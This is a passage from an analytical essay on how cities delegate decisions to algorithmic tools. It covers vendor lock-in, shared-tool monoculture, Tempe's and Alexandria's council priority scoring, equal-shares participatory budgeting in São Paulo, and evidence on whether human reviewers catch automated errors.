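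The second step is the weakest because it depends on the tool. Residents can understand a rebate rule based only on last year's electricity use more easily than an official's instinct. The step is much more convincing for a secret model that learns from thousands of records. Even when people can understand a tool, they aren't guaranteed a say in it. Amsterdam's welfare model was fairly transparent, yet councillors heard about it only just before the pilot.

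Danaher accepts that such systems can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and that careful design might make some decisions less biased. He doesn't recommend blocking them all. His argument therefore supports strict conditions on tools that exercise coercive power more than it supports a general ban.

### The mayor's ranking and the council's vote

Power can become concentrated when the mayor or city manager controls the ranking that the council sees. *Governing by Algorithm*, a Liberal Currents essay on smart cities, argues that executives adopt tools through contracts and pilot projects, so policy changes without anyone debating a new law.

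In the earlier comparison with street lighting and rent advice, street trees came last under both sets of weights. But a mayor who wants trees can put them first by setting the climate weight at 0.4 and the other two weights at 0.3 each, which gives trees a total of 2.2 and lighting and rent advice 1.9 each. Councillors who receive only the final order can't tell whether the mayor chose the weights to make trees win.

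This is a risk rather than a documented practice. Mayors and managers already drop departments' requests before the council sees a budget, so the change would be smaller than it may seem. But councillors recognise a mayor's proposal as a political choice, while they may mistake a score for a neutral finding. A council with access to the tool could, however, try its own weights in minutes, which would give it more control over the proposal than it has now.

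Bovens and Zouridis suggested that, before new rules take effect, legislators review how officials will translate them into software. A council could do the same for a budget tool by voting on the weights before anyone calculates the ranking.

### What vendors control

Vendors' power over cities is better documented. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on accounts from city employees. Three said vendors had denied cities access to data about their own employees or residents. Another three said vendors wouldn't let cities keep their data out of AI training, and two said cities couldn't opt out of new AI features.

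These are anecdotes, and the vendors might describe the same negotiations differently. The employees also reported that in some cities the staff who reviewed AI tools had no power to stop a purchase, so many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

A vendor can change how much a city delegates by adding a feature the city can't refuse. Suppose a permit office buys software that searches old applications, and an update adds a feature that ranks new applications by predicted risk. If the vendor turns the ranking on for every customer, a tool that only provided information now makes recommendations, although nobody in the city chose that. A contract can prevent this by requiring the vendor to give notice of each update and letting the city refuse new features without losing security fixes.

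Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* that heavy reliance on private vendors makes independent audits harder. A right to audit the tool therefore belongs in the contract, since a city will have much less leverage after signing.

### One judgement in many cities

When many governments use the same product, one company's judgement can influence them all. The child-welfare tool is an example. *Better Together?* reports that Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built versions for Allegheny, for Douglas County in Colorado and for the county in the study. The models differ in accuracy, but all three predict a child's removal from home within two years, so one team's choice of what to predict has shaped decisions in three counties.

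The evidence that shared tools spread the same error is stronger for hiring than for city government. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied what happens when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. It links this to worse results for some racial groups and to systemic rejection, where one employer after another rejects the same applicants. It also warns that an outage at one vendor could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers.

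The theory comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule may look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would, because the organisations' failures coincide.

Suppose ten cities each buy a different tool, and each tool has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, one city will have a flawed tool, and the other nine can help reveal the problem because their results look different. If all ten buy the same tool, the average is still one, but there is a 90% chance that no city has the flaw and a 10% chance that all of them do. If the shared tool is flawed, no neighbour has different results for comparison.

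Sharing a tool can also reduce errors. If the ten cities pool their money for testing and cut the chance of a flaw to 5%, the average number of cities affected falls to 0.5, although a flaw would still affect all ten. They would also need to fix the flaw only once.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that several common objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. In particular, it questions whether monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely. That doubt seems reasonable for many city services, since a tenant seeking rent advice usually deals with one city, while a job applicant may approach twenty employers. A builder who bids for contracts in all ten cities, however, is more exposed to systemic exclusion.

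Budget tools might also spread judgements between cities, because Tyler's software draws on other governments' data. If it misclassified youth sports in one city, it could repeat the mistake in others. There is no documented case of this, and local staff may catch such errors.

### When the analysts have gone

A city may also become unable to leave a vendor because it no longer employs anyone who can do the work. Suppose two analysts cost $200,000 a year, and the city replaces them with a tool that costs $100,000 a year. While the analysts are still there, the vendor can't charge much more than $200,000, because the city would give the work back to them. Once they have left, the city would also have to spend, say, $300,000 to recruit and train successors and rebuild their methods. Spread over a three-year contract, that adds $100,000 a year, so the vendor could charge nearly $300,000 a year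 before leaving would save the city money.

This danger is also plausible, but there is no documented case of a city that tried to leave and couldn't. The Dutch fines system shows how the expertise can disappear, even though a public agency runs it. Police officers, prosecutors and judges used to assess the circumstances of each offence. The collection agency's employees enter data, check addresses and handle payments, but make no legal assessments. If the software failed, they couldn't take over the work it replaced.

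Amsterdam avoided this problem because its caseworkers kept assessing applications throughout the welfare pilot. Having staff duplicate all of a tool's work is expensive, but a city could ask them to assess a small random sample of cases without the tool each month. That would keep their skills in use and let the city regularly compare their assessments with the tool's.

### The case for accountable discretion

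Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that front-line staff could gain some power, whereas the discussion so far assumes they lose it. Traditionally, the more freedom staff have, the harder it is to supervise them, because their decisions vary more. The idea of "accountable discretion" is that AI can loosen this trade-off by giving staff better information while recording what they decide.

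Stephen Goldsmith gave examples in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School. A traffic engineer could look up crash data and pedestrian counts at once and adjust a walk signal, instead of waiting months for a change in procedure. A supervisor who used to check a small sample of inspections could look for patterns in all of them, such as an inspector who gives warnings where colleagues give fines, or penalties that vary suspiciously with race or neighbourhood.

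The comparison with human judgement strengthens their case. Even Liberal Currents, which is critical of smart cities, accepts that officials' reasons were often undocumented and that software leaves a record, though few people can read it. The official who turned down the student who had a car might have behaved differently if his superiors could have compared his decisions with other officials'.

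But Goldsmith and Yang offer a theory and no measurements, and their diagram of AI increasing both discretion and accountability only illustrates that theory. The research they review found that technology widens discretion in some tasks and narrows it in others. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they used. Similarly, a log can record that an inspector gave a warning but not the reason for it.

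Managers would gain much of the new oversight, because they could use the log to watch their staff more closely than before. Voters benefit only if councillors and residents can use the records too. Goldsmith and Yang support giving them that access, and also warn that power could become concentrated among a few technology providers.

Their view is closer to that of Bovens and Zouridis than it first appears. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that discretion "moves", with some going to supervisors, some to the system's designers and some staying with front-line staff. The two sides disagree mainly about how much stays with front-line staff. A city could measure this by comparing how many decisions inspectors make without a manager's approval before and after it adopts the tool, and by counting how often they depart from the tool's recommendations.

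### Four tests of who is in control

Councillors, journalists and residents can test a particular tool without understanding its code.

To find out who can change the weights, a councillor can ask the budget director to double the weight of one priority during a meeting and show the new ranking. If the director has to ask the vendor, the city doesn't fully control its own priorities. If the model learns its weights from past cases, changing one by hand may make little sense, so the councillor should instead ask who can change the model's aim, data and threshold.

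Before a vote, the council should be able to see which items just missed the cutoff and how the ranking would change under different weights. If only the mayor's office can see this, the council can't properly question the list it is choosing from.

The city should be able to name an official with the authority to switch the tool off, and to say when staff last did the work without it. If nobody remembers, the official may not be able to use that authority in practice. A trial week without the tool would show whether staff can still do the work.

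A contract may give the city ownership of its data but leave it with files that no other system can read. At least a year before the contract ends, the city should ask for a complete copy, including past scores and staff corrections, and have someone outside the vendor try to use it. If the city discovers the problem in the final month, it will probably have to renew.

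## Letting councils and residents set the priorities

If a council chooses the aims and a tool only applies them, the people who set the priorities still have to face voters. Residents can also choose directly, by voting on projects. In both cases people make the political choices and leave the arithmetic to software, but somebody still has to turn the aims into numbers, and that can change what the aims mean.

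### Tempe's hundred points

Tempe, an Arizona city of about 190,000 people, asks its seven council members to rank the city's aims before staff draft the budget. The exercise, START, needs no AI. City of Tempe's *Acceleration Models and Performance-Led Budgeting* and the memo that Alexandria's Budget and Fiscal Affairs Advisory Committee wrote about it describe the steps:

1. In November, staff send members a list of about 100 performance measures, each with a target, such as reducing fatal and serious crashes to zero. The list also shows which services people rate as important but unsatisfactory in the city's surveys.
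2. Each member, working alone, spreads a theoretical $100 over the measures.
3. Staff add up the points and present a ranking in December.
4. Departments and the city manager consult the ranking as they prepare the budget, which the council adopts in June.
5. For each of the five or so measures that the council wants to speed up, staff from several departments form a team. The teams meet every two weeks and report to the city's senior managers every quarter.

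The points give members a say before the manager has made many of the choices. They don't allocate any money, and the council can ignore them when it votes.

The committee's memo gives the results for November 2024, and City of Tempe's *City Council S.T.A.R.T. Tool Results* (2025) gives those for the following year. The members shared 700 points each time.

| Measure | November 2024 | December 2025 |
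| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending homelessness | 80 | 60 |
| Housing inventory ratio | 65 | none |
| Feeling of safety in your neighbourhood | 40 | 70 |
| Satisfaction with police services | 40 | 30 |
| Pavement quality | 40 | 30 |
| Tree and shade canopy | 35 | 45 |
| Property code enforcement | 30 | 10 |
| Feeling of safety in parks | 30 | 95 |
| Serious traffic crashes | 30 | 20 |
| Employee turnover | 25 | 20 |
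| Quality of business services | 10 | 40 |

The committee calls the 2024 results "unambiguous", which seems too strong, since the top measure received only 11% of the points. In 2025 just three measures (safety in parks, safety in neighbourhoods and homelessness) had the support of at least four of the seven members, and 20 of the 32 measures that received any points were supported by only one. Staff can reasonably treat the first three as the council's priorities, but the order of the rest depends on one or two members.

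Limits on how many points a member can give each measure make the ranking clearer. *Tempe rolls out START performance-led budgeting and TAP acceleration program* (2025), a machine-written summary of a council meeting, says that a member who supports a measure must give it between 10 and 30 points, so nobody can back more than ten measures. City of Tempe's *City Council START Tool Results* shows that in November 2022, when members could give a measure a single point, they spread their points over 77 measures. The five measures with the most points held 22% of the total then, compared with 44% in 2025.

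Tempe has also become more open about each council member's priorities. The 2022 results identify members only by number, while the 2025 results name them. A resident who thinks the city neglects its roads can now see which two members gave pavement any points, and can ask the other five why they gave it none.

It is not known whether any of this changes what Tempe spends or achieves. When Alexandria's Budget and Fiscal Affairs Advisory Committee discussed START in May 2026, one member asked what Tempe had gained from it, and a colleague said he might ask Tempe's staff (*Summary Minutes*, 2026). The memo that followed in July calls START "proven" but gives no figures on its effects. Finding out would require comparing Tempe with other cities, as Mitchell did for priority-based budgeting.

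### Alexandria's version

Alexandria is similar in size to Tempe and also has a seven-member council and a city manager. In July 2026 the Budget and Fiscal Affairs Advisory Committee recommended that the city try START, beginning with the fiscal 2028 budget. Besides the public limits and the fairness check already mentioned, the committee wants the city to publish each member's scores within 30 days.

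The memo contradicts itself on publishing the scores. It recommends that Alexandria publish each member's scores "as Tempe does", but a table near the end lists Tempe's individual scores as private and proposes the same for Alexandria. The memo's list of individual scores for 2024 also credits the mayor with 30 points and another member with 170, although each had 100. The totals add up, so somebody probably entered some of the mayor's points in the wrong column. Residents who relied on that list would question the wrong person, so members should confirm their scores before the city publishes them.

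The committee prefers a maximum of 20 points per measure and no minimum in the first year, so each member would have to choose at least five measures. A later option would require at least one point for every measure. With 50 measures, that would use up half of each member's 100 points before she had expressed any preference, and with Tempe's list of about 106, she wouldn't have enough points.

The fairness check would use a questionnaire that Alexandria already applies to budget proposals. It has five questions, such as who benefits and who bears the burden, each worth up to 4 points. The city could use the total to adjust the START ranking, or it could keep any measure scoring below 9 out of the top group. The committee leaves the method of adjustment open, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose road surfacing gets 40 START points and 10 for equity, while preschool gets 25 and 18.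 Preschool ranks first if staff multiply the two numbers (450 to 400), but surfacing does if they add them (50 to 43).

Oddly, the questionnaire's scale gives higher scores to proposals that could make inequities worse (4 to 8) than to those with no particular connection to equity (0 to 3). Under either method, a harmful proposal would gain more from the adjustment than a neutral one.

START would be cheap. The committee estimates 200 to 300 hours of staff work in the first year and about half that afterwards, and a spreadsheet would be enough software. At $50 an hour, the first year would cost $10,000 to $15,000. A member pointed out in May that the current budget already contains $300,000 for developing uses of AI. At the same meeting, staff said they were not aware of any official city policy on AI.

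It is not clear whether the council has taken up the recommendation. The committee's schedule allows 15 months of preparation before members score anything, so even a start in July 2026 would have been too late for the 2028 budget. Work on that budget has begun without any confirmed START results. The council held its budget retreat on 7 November. The final vote is scheduled for 28 April (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria's budget season opens Saturday with a four-hour retreat*). The city manager expects a shortfall of $10 million to $15 million and has asked every department to propose a 3% cut (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria leaders brace for budget cuts, potential tax increases*).

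Those proposals may well add up to more than the shortfall. Alexandria's budget is almost $1 billion, and nearly 30% of it goes to schools, according to *Alexandria City Council to kick off budget talks Saturday in annual retreat* (Cullum, 2026). If the cuts apply to everything except schools, they total roughly $20 million. Someone will have to decide which cuts not to make, and a ranking by the council would have helped.

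### How equal shares divides a budget

Participatory budgeting lets residents choose the projects. Typically, residents propose ideas, staff check whether they are feasible, residents vote, and the city funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. This can leave a large minority with none of the projects they voted for.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of $100. Projects A and B cost $50 each, and the same six voters support both. Project C costs $40, and the other four voters support it. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, it chooses A and B, and the four supporters of C get nothing for their share of the money.

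The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $10, which can pay only for projects she supports. A project's supporters split its cost equally. If one of them has too little left, she pays what she has and the others cover the rest. In one common version, the city repeatedly buys the project with the lowest price per supporter, as long as its supporters can afford it:

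- A and B each cost $50 ÷ 6 = $8.33 per supporter, and C costs $40 ÷ 4 = $10. A and B tie, so the city draws lots. Suppose A wins.
- A's six supporters now have $1.67 each, or $10 together. They can't afford B.
- C's four supporters have $10 each, exactly enough to buy C.

| | A's and B's six supporters | C's four supporters | Money spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote count | Two projects | None | $100 |
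| Equal shares | One project | One project | $90 |

Equal shares is a fixed rule, not an AI tool, though a city with dozens of projects needs a computer to apply it. If the city publishes the anonymous ballots, anyone can repeat the calculation. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used the method for real votes in 2023.

This rule has drawbacks. In the example, $10 is left over, and the city needs another rule for spending it. Supporters of B can also complain that six people wanted their project and only four wanted C. The six have already had most of their share, but a council that believes the majority should decide each project may not accept that as a reason to fund C instead.

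Voters can also try to game it. Suppose one of A's supporters wants a $10 bench that nobody else wants. If she votes honestly, she pays $8.33 towards A and doesn't get the bench unless the city spends leftover money on it. If she votes only for the bench, the other five can still buy A for $10 each, and she gets both. But she would need to know how the others were going to vote, which is much harder in a city than among ten people. Voting only for the bench would also be a bad gamble if A might fail without her.

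### Who votes in São Paulo

A fair counting rule can't help people who don't vote. Sousa, da Silva and colleagues studied São Paulo's Citizen Budget in *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025). The programme sets aside R$10 million for each of the city's 32 districts. In 2025 residents submitted 2,414 proposals, 60% of them at public hearings and the rest online. Elected local councils chose ten from each district and added five of their own. City staff then rejected 30% as unfeasible, and residents ranked up to five of the rest.

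Districts on the outskirts averaged 320 votes and those in the centre 85. São Paulo has about 12 million inhabitants, or 375,000 per district, so even on the outskirts fewer than one resident in a thousand voted. Each vote helped to direct about R$31,000 on the outskirts and about R$118,000 in the centre. The result is non-binding, so the city government can refuse the projects that residents choose.

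People on the outskirts gave priority to sanitation and street lighting, while those in the centre preferred walking and cycling projects and cultural facilities. Every district receives the same sum, so neither group can outvote the other. Critics object that equal funding ignores how much poorer some districts are.

If São Paulo pooled the money and used equal shares citywide, turnout would decide where the money went. If two districts with 320 and 85 voters pooled their R$20 million, the first would control R$15.8 million and the second R$4.2 million. In 2025 pooling would have favoured the outskirts, where turnout was higher, but it would have favoured the centre if turnout had been higher there. A city can prevent such swings by fixing each district's budget according to need and using equal shares only within districts.

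Some residents also had more help than others. In 2025 the city began letting local councils appeal when staff rejected a proposal, and gave them five working days to write a detailed technical or legal argument. Councils filed 217 appeals, of which 18% changed the decision and 73% came from areas with better-organised councils.

### AI that reads comments and drafts proposals

São Paulo's participation office has seven civil servants, about one for every 345 proposals. An AI tool could group similar proposals and summarise each group, or help residents write and translate proposals. Sousa and colleagues discuss these uses as possibilities, without trial results, and warn that a tool could leave out minority views or reinforce polarisation. The Budget and Fiscal Affairs Advisory Committee says some basic pilots, including tools that detect the mood of comments, cost less than $10,000. It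 also found few case studies of what cities had gained from AI. There is little evidence yet that these tools bring in more residents or represent them accurately.

The machine-written summary of Tempe's council meeting is a small example of what to expect. It reports the limits of 10 and 30 points, which the Alexandria committee believed Tempe did not disclose, and the scores that members gave a few weeks later fit those limits. But it calls the city's follow-up teams the "Targeted Acceleration Program", when Tempe calls them Tempe Accelerates Performance. The mistake is harmless, and the Alexandria memo also gets the name wrong, even though people approved it. A similar mistake could matter much more if it reported a resident's conditional support as unconditional. The publisher warns readers about errors and refers them to the video, but few people will watch it.

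Leaving things out is a bigger danger than getting names wrong, because readers of a summary can't see what is missing. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a plan to move a library. Most write about opening hours, but 30 point out that wheelchair users can't get into the new building. A summary of the most common themes might leave out those 30 comments, which may be the most important because the defect they describe could make the plan unlawful.

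Staff can test for this by reading a random sample of comments and comparing it with the summary. If they check 100 and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the tool would misrepresent about 72 of São Paulo's 2,414 proposals. Councillors should also be able to open the comments behind each theme, as Surrey's staff could open the contract clause behind each finding.

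Help with drafting might do more for equality than summaries would. São Paulo's weaker local councils could use an AI tool to turn a complaint about a rejected proposal into the formal argument that an appeal requires. But the extra appeals would go to the same seven civil servants, who already couldn't examine every appeal thoroughly in time. A city that makes appeals easier to write also has to fund more staff time to review them, or it will be inviting appeals that nobody considers properly.

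AI may also be the wrong remedy for low turnout. In São Paulo, 92% of online participation came from desktop computers and only 8% from phones. Many people who own a phone have no computer, so a voting page that works well on a small screen could bring in more of them than a chatbot would.

### Turning an aim into a score

Even if everyone votes and the council agrees on its aims, staff or a vendor must still translate those aims into something a tool can count.

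In Tempe's 2022 exercise, the top priorities depended heavily on how staff combined the points. They sorted the measures by median, the middle of the seven scores when put in order. That favours measures with broad support, and it put homelessness, pavement, safety in parks, housing and police satisfaction at the top. Sorting by total points would have kept only pavement and homelessness in the top five, and added trees, safety in neighbourhoods and satisfaction with the city's website. The website would have made the list mainly because one member gave it 20 of the 26 points it received. Tempe has since switched to sorting by average, which gives the same order as the total. Either method is defensible, but the council should choose one before anyone sees the scores.

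The choice of measures to list matters as much. In November 2024, safety in neighbourhoods, safety in parks and satisfaction with the police received a total of 110 points, more than homelessness, which came first with 80. If the list had combined the three into a single measure of feeling safe, it might well have come first. But homelessness and housing could also have been combined, and together they received 145. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result without changing how anyone allocates their points.

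A change in the list can also make a priority seem to disappear. The housing inventory ratio, which tracks whether the city has the right mix of affordable and market-rate homes, came second in 2024 and received no points in 2025. According to the machine-written summary, staff planned to merge housing measures into a new index of household economic stability. That index received 10 points, all from one member. Members may have lost interest in housing, or they may not have looked for it under that name.

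Even when one priority clearly wins, staff may still make most of the decisions. Tempe's target for safety in parks is a satisfaction rating among the top tenth of comparable American cities. Staff could pursue it with lighting, patrols or a publicity campaign, but only the first two would make anyone safer. Alexandria's measures are even looser. Its first priority is to "advance housing opportunities", but the committee's measures for it include new business licences and the share of businesses that stay in the city. A tool that applied those measures correctly could report progress on housing when the city had only licensed more businesses.

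São Paulo's staff also change residents' own proposals when they rewrite the winning ideas in the budget's standard language. "Build daycare center", for example, becomes "expansion of daycare network". The new wording lets the city add places at an existing nursery across the district, which may be sensible but isn't what people voted for. The city could ask whoever proposed the project to approve the new wording before it goes into the budget.

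Alexandria's committee suggests a similar safeguard, a public comment period on the list of measures before council members score them. A parent could then point out that business licences don't provide housing. The council could also vote on the list, the limits and the sorting method together, which would take one evening and leave fewer political choices to staff and vendors.

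## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

Even when a council has chosen the aims and voted on the measures, the tool that applies them will get some cases wrong. Cities usually promise that staff will catch these mistakes. Amsterdam planned for an employee to check every application its welfare model flagged, and Centralia's ordinance requires staff to check what its AI tools write. The value of these checks depends on how many mistakes reviewers find and how often they change something that was right.

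### Three forms of oversight

A city can have a person check every recommendation before it takes effect, or only a sample. It can also give the main decision to a council or another public body, which would decide whether staff may use the tool at all and what would require them to stop.

| | A person checks every case | A person checks a sample | An institution decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
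| Time | A few minutes on each case, however many there are | Much longer on far fewer cases | Months of testing before launch, then regular reviews |
| Information | The original file as well as the tool's score | The file and what happened later | Test results that show how staff perform with the tool |
| Authority | Power to change a recommendation without a long procedure | Power to reopen similar cases | Power to refuse the tool, suspend it or end the contract |
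| Incentives | No speed target that punishes careful work | Independence from the team that bought the tool | A named leader who answers in public for the choice |

Checking every case is the only one of these methods that can protect each resident before harm happens, but it takes a lot of time. At six minutes a file, 10,000 files take 1,000 hours. In half that time, staff could study a random sample of 1,000 files for 30 minutes each and learn much more about how often the tool is wrong, but they would leave 9,000 files unread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for people who supervise a system from above, who can oversee many cases but see harm to individuals late.

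A city benefits office could check every refusal, sample the approvals, and report both error rates to the council, which would decide each year whether to keep the tool.

### How 490 decisions stay wrong

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 of them are wrong. Staff review them all and catch 40% of the mistakes, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct recommendations.

- They correct 500 × 40% = 200 mistakes and miss 300.
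- They introduce 9,500 × 2% = 190 new ones.
- In total, 300 + 190 = 490 decisions are still wrong.

The review reduced the number of errors by ten. At the earlier estimate of six minutes a file and $50 an hour, that is $5,000 per error. The review would still look effective to an outsider, because staff intervened 390 times and were right slightly more than half the time.

Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides does a lot of damage. If reviewers overturned only 0.2% of the correct recommendations, they would introduce 19 errors and the total would fall to 319. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

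share of mistakes caught × number of wrong recommendations > share of correct ones overturned × number of correct recommendations

The count also gives every error the same weight. The review is well worth having if the 200 corrected mistakes would have stopped people's rent payments and the 190 new ones are small overpayments, but residents would be better off without it if the reverse is true.

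### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In the most relevant recent experiment, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about the food stamp rules. The caseworkers came from non-profits in Los Angeles and help residents apply for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

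On average, the chatbots helped. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the answers right, compared with 57% for those with the least accurate chatbots and 76% for those with the most accurate. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it cut accuracy from 38% to 18.5%. The drop was largest, about two-thirds, on the easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the caseworkers working alone answered correctly.

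The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. The caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They also took no more time when they had a chatbot, spending a median of 37 seconds on each question, compared with 38 without one.

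The task was harder than in an office because Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, but easier because nobody had to write prompts or deal with a waiting client.

Community health workers in India did somewhat better in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025). On questions with fairly clear answers, such as vaccination schedules, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They resisted about 41% of the mistakes, close to the 40% in the invented example, but also rejected about 15% of the correct answers. If city reviewers did the same with the 10,000 recommendations, about 1,750 decisions would be wrong, more than three times as many as with no review. Reviewers would probably reject fewer correct recommendations if only 5% of the recommendations were wrong, but the example's assumption that they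 would reject only 2% may well be generous.

### When people overrule it

The best evidence for review comes from real decisions by call workers in Allegheny County, which introduced its child-neglect score in August 2016. A technical fault then fed some wrong data into the model, often by recording zeros where a family had a history, so the workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

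The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, they sent almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher to investigation, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

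Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that the tool flagged, and they investigated 66% of all flagged calls. They investigated 57% of the calls flagged only because of the fault, which is not much lower.

The workers weren't ignoring the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the calls whose recalculated score was high enough for such a flag, up from 58% before.

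The three researchers think several conditions helped the workers. They could still hear the call and open the county's records, which often contained the correct information the model had missed. They had also learned to judge calls before the score existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study measures how workers coped with faulty inputs. Workers may find it much harder to notice a bad prediction when the model has the right facts.

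Other experiments suggest that people follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it again made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This selective pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal.

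In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers tested a mock system for predicting crime, and trusted and followed advice that agreed with their own intuition. Explanations of the advice did not affect their trust. Reviewers like these will catch mistakes that clash with their experience but are likely to approve ones that confirm their prejudices. This is a problem for cities that hope a person and a tool will cancel out each other's biases.

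### What makes a reviewer look

The call workers in Allegheny could consult the records, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only their memory and the chatbot. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. But access to the facts only helps reviewers who use it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check a chatbot's answers against other sources. Some always checked and some never did, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone.

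The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they held a favourable view of AI. A city also makes overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it if staff must justify every override in writing but can accept with one click. Allegheny's requirement for supervisor approval adds work in the same way. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes it harder to reject a false alarm.

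Reviewers also need an accurate idea of how often the tool fails. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained planted errors. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong numbers got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong number got through in 22.5% of the drafts. Across the experiment, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it opened a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which it never opened such a line. The experiment was small and people may behave differently, but a city shouldn't give staff only the vendor's advertised accuracy.

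Incentives can also make reviewers more careful. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. Reducing their mental workload also helps. A manager who holds staff responsible for mistakes but gives them 200 files a day leaves them too little time to examine each one thoroughly.

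### What a more accurate tool changes

A better tool makes fewer mistakes, which is good for residents whether or not anyone reviews them. It also changes what the reviewer adds. If the reviewers in the example still catch 40% of mistakes and wrongly overturn 2% of correct recommendations, the results for 10,000 cases are:

| Tool's mistakes | Mistakes caught | Correct ones overturned | Wrong after review |
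| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

The same reviewers who remove 640 errors from a poor tool's output add 158 to a very good tool's. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes when the tool makes fewer than about 476.

Reviewers' rates will probably change as the tool improves. They may overturn fewer correct recommendations as they come to trust it. But they may also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If the catch rate in the bottom row fell to 20%, 278 decisions would be wrong.

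Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment also failed to follow many correct suggestions. Once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, their accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's. Those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate scored 76%, though they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

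This doesn't justify letting the city's chatbot answer by itself. The custom chatbot that inspired the experiment scored 85% on multiple-choice questions and 76% on a smaller set of open-ended ones, which are closer to what clients ask. A tool with a high average score can also be wrong often for a particular group of residents. But when a tool is very accurate, it makes more sense for reviewers to focus on decisions that could do serious harm, or on cases where they have information that the tool lacks, than to check every file briefly.

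### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

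He finds little evidence to support any of them. An agency can avoid a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion can make matters worse. American judges have often overridden risk scores to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines "meaningful". The usual remedies are weak, since explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training.

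Green's second argument is that these rules, which are meant to protect residents, can make a bad tool look acceptable. A city that doubts a tool is accurate or fair ought to ask whether to use it at all, but a promise of human review lets it skip that question. The city then uses the tool despite its faults, and when the tool harms someone, the blame falls on the employee who approved the result rather than on the leaders who bought the system.

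Green cites Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work but also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use it were more responsible than the detective. He also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some decisions, and that its errors matter when it does.

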